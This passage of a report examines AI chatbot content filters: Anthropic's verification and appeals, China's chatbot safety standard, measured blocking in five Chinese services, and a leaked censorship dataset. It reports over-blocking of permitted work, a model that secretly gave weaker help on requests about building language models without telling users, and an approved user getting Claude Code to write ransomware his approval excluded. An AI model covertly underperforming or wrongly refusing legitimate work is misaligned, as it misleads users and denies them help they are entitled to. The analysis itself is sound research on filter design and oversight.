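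There is little evidence on how well such schemes work. Helton was approved within a few days, but then got Claude Code to write ransomware, which his approval specifically excluded. This was one person's test of an older model, before the current tiers were introduced, but it suggests that verification can loosen a filter more than the company intends. Verification can also loosen a filter too little, since Anthropic warns that approved users may still have permitted work blocked. Neither company's description of its scheme gives the share of wrongful blocks it prevents.

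Another weakness is that approval takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. The attacker at Hugging Face spread through several internal systems over a weekend, so a defender who applied when the attack began might have got an answer only after it was over. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident. It also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

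The engineer writing as techtipsy objects to handing over a passport and giving up any exemption from data storage in order to protect a product. The complaint about exemptions is only partly right, because organisations that already have one for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Everyone else in the programme has to let Anthropic retain data, which the company says it needs to detect misuse.

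techtipsy also argues that criminals don't need approval because they can use models without safeguards. This is a good argument against blocking anything those models can do equally well. Anthropic accepts part of it, since for Fable 5 it aims to block only the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. But its safety margin reaches well beyond that aim, and for requests in the margin the filter may cost defenders more than it costs attackers.

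### Appeals and harmless examples

In a September email to an applicant, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting wrongful blocks. The company said staff would review the specific block and use the feedback to help refine its safeguards. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help section also lists a page on warnings and appeals. To show that these routes work, the company could publish how many reports it receives, how many it upholds and whether similar requests get through afterwards.

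A successful appeal also gives the company an example of a harmless request to train on. But users have to notice the mistake, find the form and be willing to explain their work, so appeals will miss many people who were wrongly blocked.

The best measured results come from changing the rules and the training examples. Anthropic did this for biology questions and Sangfor did it for role play, and both changes also helped users who never complained.

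### What Chinese chatbot providers must block

Chinese providers have to follow the state's list of forbidden content, set out in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, including discrimination, invasion of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The first group of eight includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, as well as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image".

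An appendix describes how to test a service:

| Material | Minimum size | Updated at least | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 terms | Weekly | None given |
| Questions that might draw harmful answers | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | Monthly | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 500 | Monthly | No more than 5% refused |

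The last requirement limits over-blocking. The questions that a general chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and heroic martyrs, so a provider cannot pass by refusing everything about China. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each of the two sets, those the chatbot should refuse and those it should answer. If they draw exactly 300 from each, it must refuse at least 285 from the first set and no more than 15 from the second.

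Providers must also check users' messages with keywords, classifiers or other means, and announce that they will suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" content. Someone who keeps rewording an innocent question after a filter blocks it could therefore lose access.

The standard labels the appendix as reference material. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced while companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

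### Blocking in five Chinese chatbots

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, measured blocking in March 2025, before the standard took effect. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They asked five chatbots each version five times, in a new chat each time, and examined the data passing between the browser and the service to find where each block happened.

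| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Share | Most common place of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 78% | The answer |
| Kimi | 117 | 49% | The answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 37% | The answer |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% | The user's message |
| Doubao | 14 | 6% | The user's message |

These figures cover only filters outside the model. If a chatbot is trained to refuse or to repeat the official view, those answers do not count as blocked, so Doubao's low figure does not mean it discusses politics freely. The questions were also chosen to be sensitive, so ordinary users would run into far fewer blocks.

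In four of the five services, filters on the user's message blocked the same questions every time. Filters on the answer were much less consistent. Of the 349 questions they blocked at least once, they blocked only 29 on all five tries. This is consistent with a filter that reacts to particular content the model includes in only some of its answers. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who leads China, for example, the model correctly named Xi Jinping, and then a filter replaced the answer with a warning.

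Studies that count refusals for any reason report very different rates. JadeGate's blog post *What Chinese LLMs Censor (And What They Don't)*, which collects other people's results, lists a refusal rate of about 36% for DeepSeek in one study and 92% for a later version in another test. The post is a weak source, but the gap is a good reason not to compare percentages from tests with different questions.

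A slanted answer is also weak evidence of a filter, because a model can learn a government's view from its training text. Fortune (2026) reports on research, including a paper in *Nature*, suggesting that China's control of information may affect American models too. The research does not show that the Chinese government deliberately manipulated those models. The traffic measurements are stronger evidence of filtering because they recorded services stopping or removing answers.

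### The leaked dataset

A dataset that leaked in early 2025 partly shows how someone planned to detect political speech with a language model. It contains 133,000 pieces of content and instructions for the model to classify and rank sensitive material, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Its 38 categories include ordinary topics such as sport and culture, but its main purpose seems to be sorting content about public opinion.

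*Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) lists political satire, corruption, military matters, Taiwanese politics and labour disputes among the system's targets. Satire often criticises by allusion, without any word that a keyword list would contain, so detecting it requires a model that can interpret the text.

The dataset's contents are documented, but its origin is unknown. Claims that a government body ordered it or that anyone put the finished system into use are inferences. The dataset also appears to concern online content in general, so it is not direct evidence of how Chinese companies train their chatbot filters.

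### Whether evasions feed political filters

These sources make it plausible that Chinese companies train political filters on users' attempts to evade them, but none of them shows it. The national standard requires providers to monitor what users enter, deal promptly with the safety problems they find and improve the model through further training. A company that noticed people using a new code word for a forbidden subject would have to respond, and adding examples of it to the training data would be an obvious way to do so.

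Ablove and colleagues found that Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi all blocked a question about a well-known code phrase for the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Chinese internet users invented the phrase to get around censorship, so these filters cover at least one old workaround. But the phrase is so famous that any censor could add it to a list by hand, without looking at chatbot logs.

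Sangfor is the closest documented case of the full process. The company helped draft the national standard, and it retrains its filter on examples that get past it in live use. But its detailed results are for gambling and role-play jailbreaks, so it would be a guess to say the company does the same with political criticism.

### Telling a safety filter from a censor's

The consequences of reporting an evasion depend on what the filter blocks. Reporting a way past a weapons filter helps protect possible victims, but reporting how people get past a filter to discuss a massacre helps the government silence them. Even research that exposes censorship can help censors. Ablove and colleagues found that some services send most of an answer to the user's computer before removing it, and the companies can use the published finding to stop this.

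Narrow filters against mass-casualty weapons differ in kind from political filters, because they withhold instructions that could kill many people and that nobody needs in order to criticise a government. But China's standard puts terrorism and subversion in the same group, so a provider may use one classifier for both. The training method doesn't prevent political censorship either. A constitution that listed political satire as harmful could be used to generate training examples as easily as Anthropic's list for chemical weapons.

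Publishing a filter's rules helps outsiders see what a company intends to block. Anthropic has published detailed categories for its cybersecurity filter and invited criticism of them. China's rules are also public, but phrases like "harming the national image" are broad enough to cover almost any criticism. Published rules are a useful safeguard only if they are specific and the people they affect can challenge them.

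Outside auditors could check whether a filter follows its rules. They could send a weapons filter thousands of lawful political messages, including satire and coded criticism, and see whether it blocks them more often than other harmless text. They could also read a sample of blocked conversations, with users' names removed. China's standard already provides for testing and limits needless refusals, but the state's list of risks determines which questions a chatbot should refuse. Independent auditors would need to choose their own questions and be free to publish the results.

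Wrongly blocked users would also need to know that a filter exists before they could appeal. Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the models would detect requests about developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. A user who doesn't know this is happening has no reason to appeal or reword the request. After a public outcry, the company apologised and said it would send such requests to a weaker model and notify users. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction altogether.
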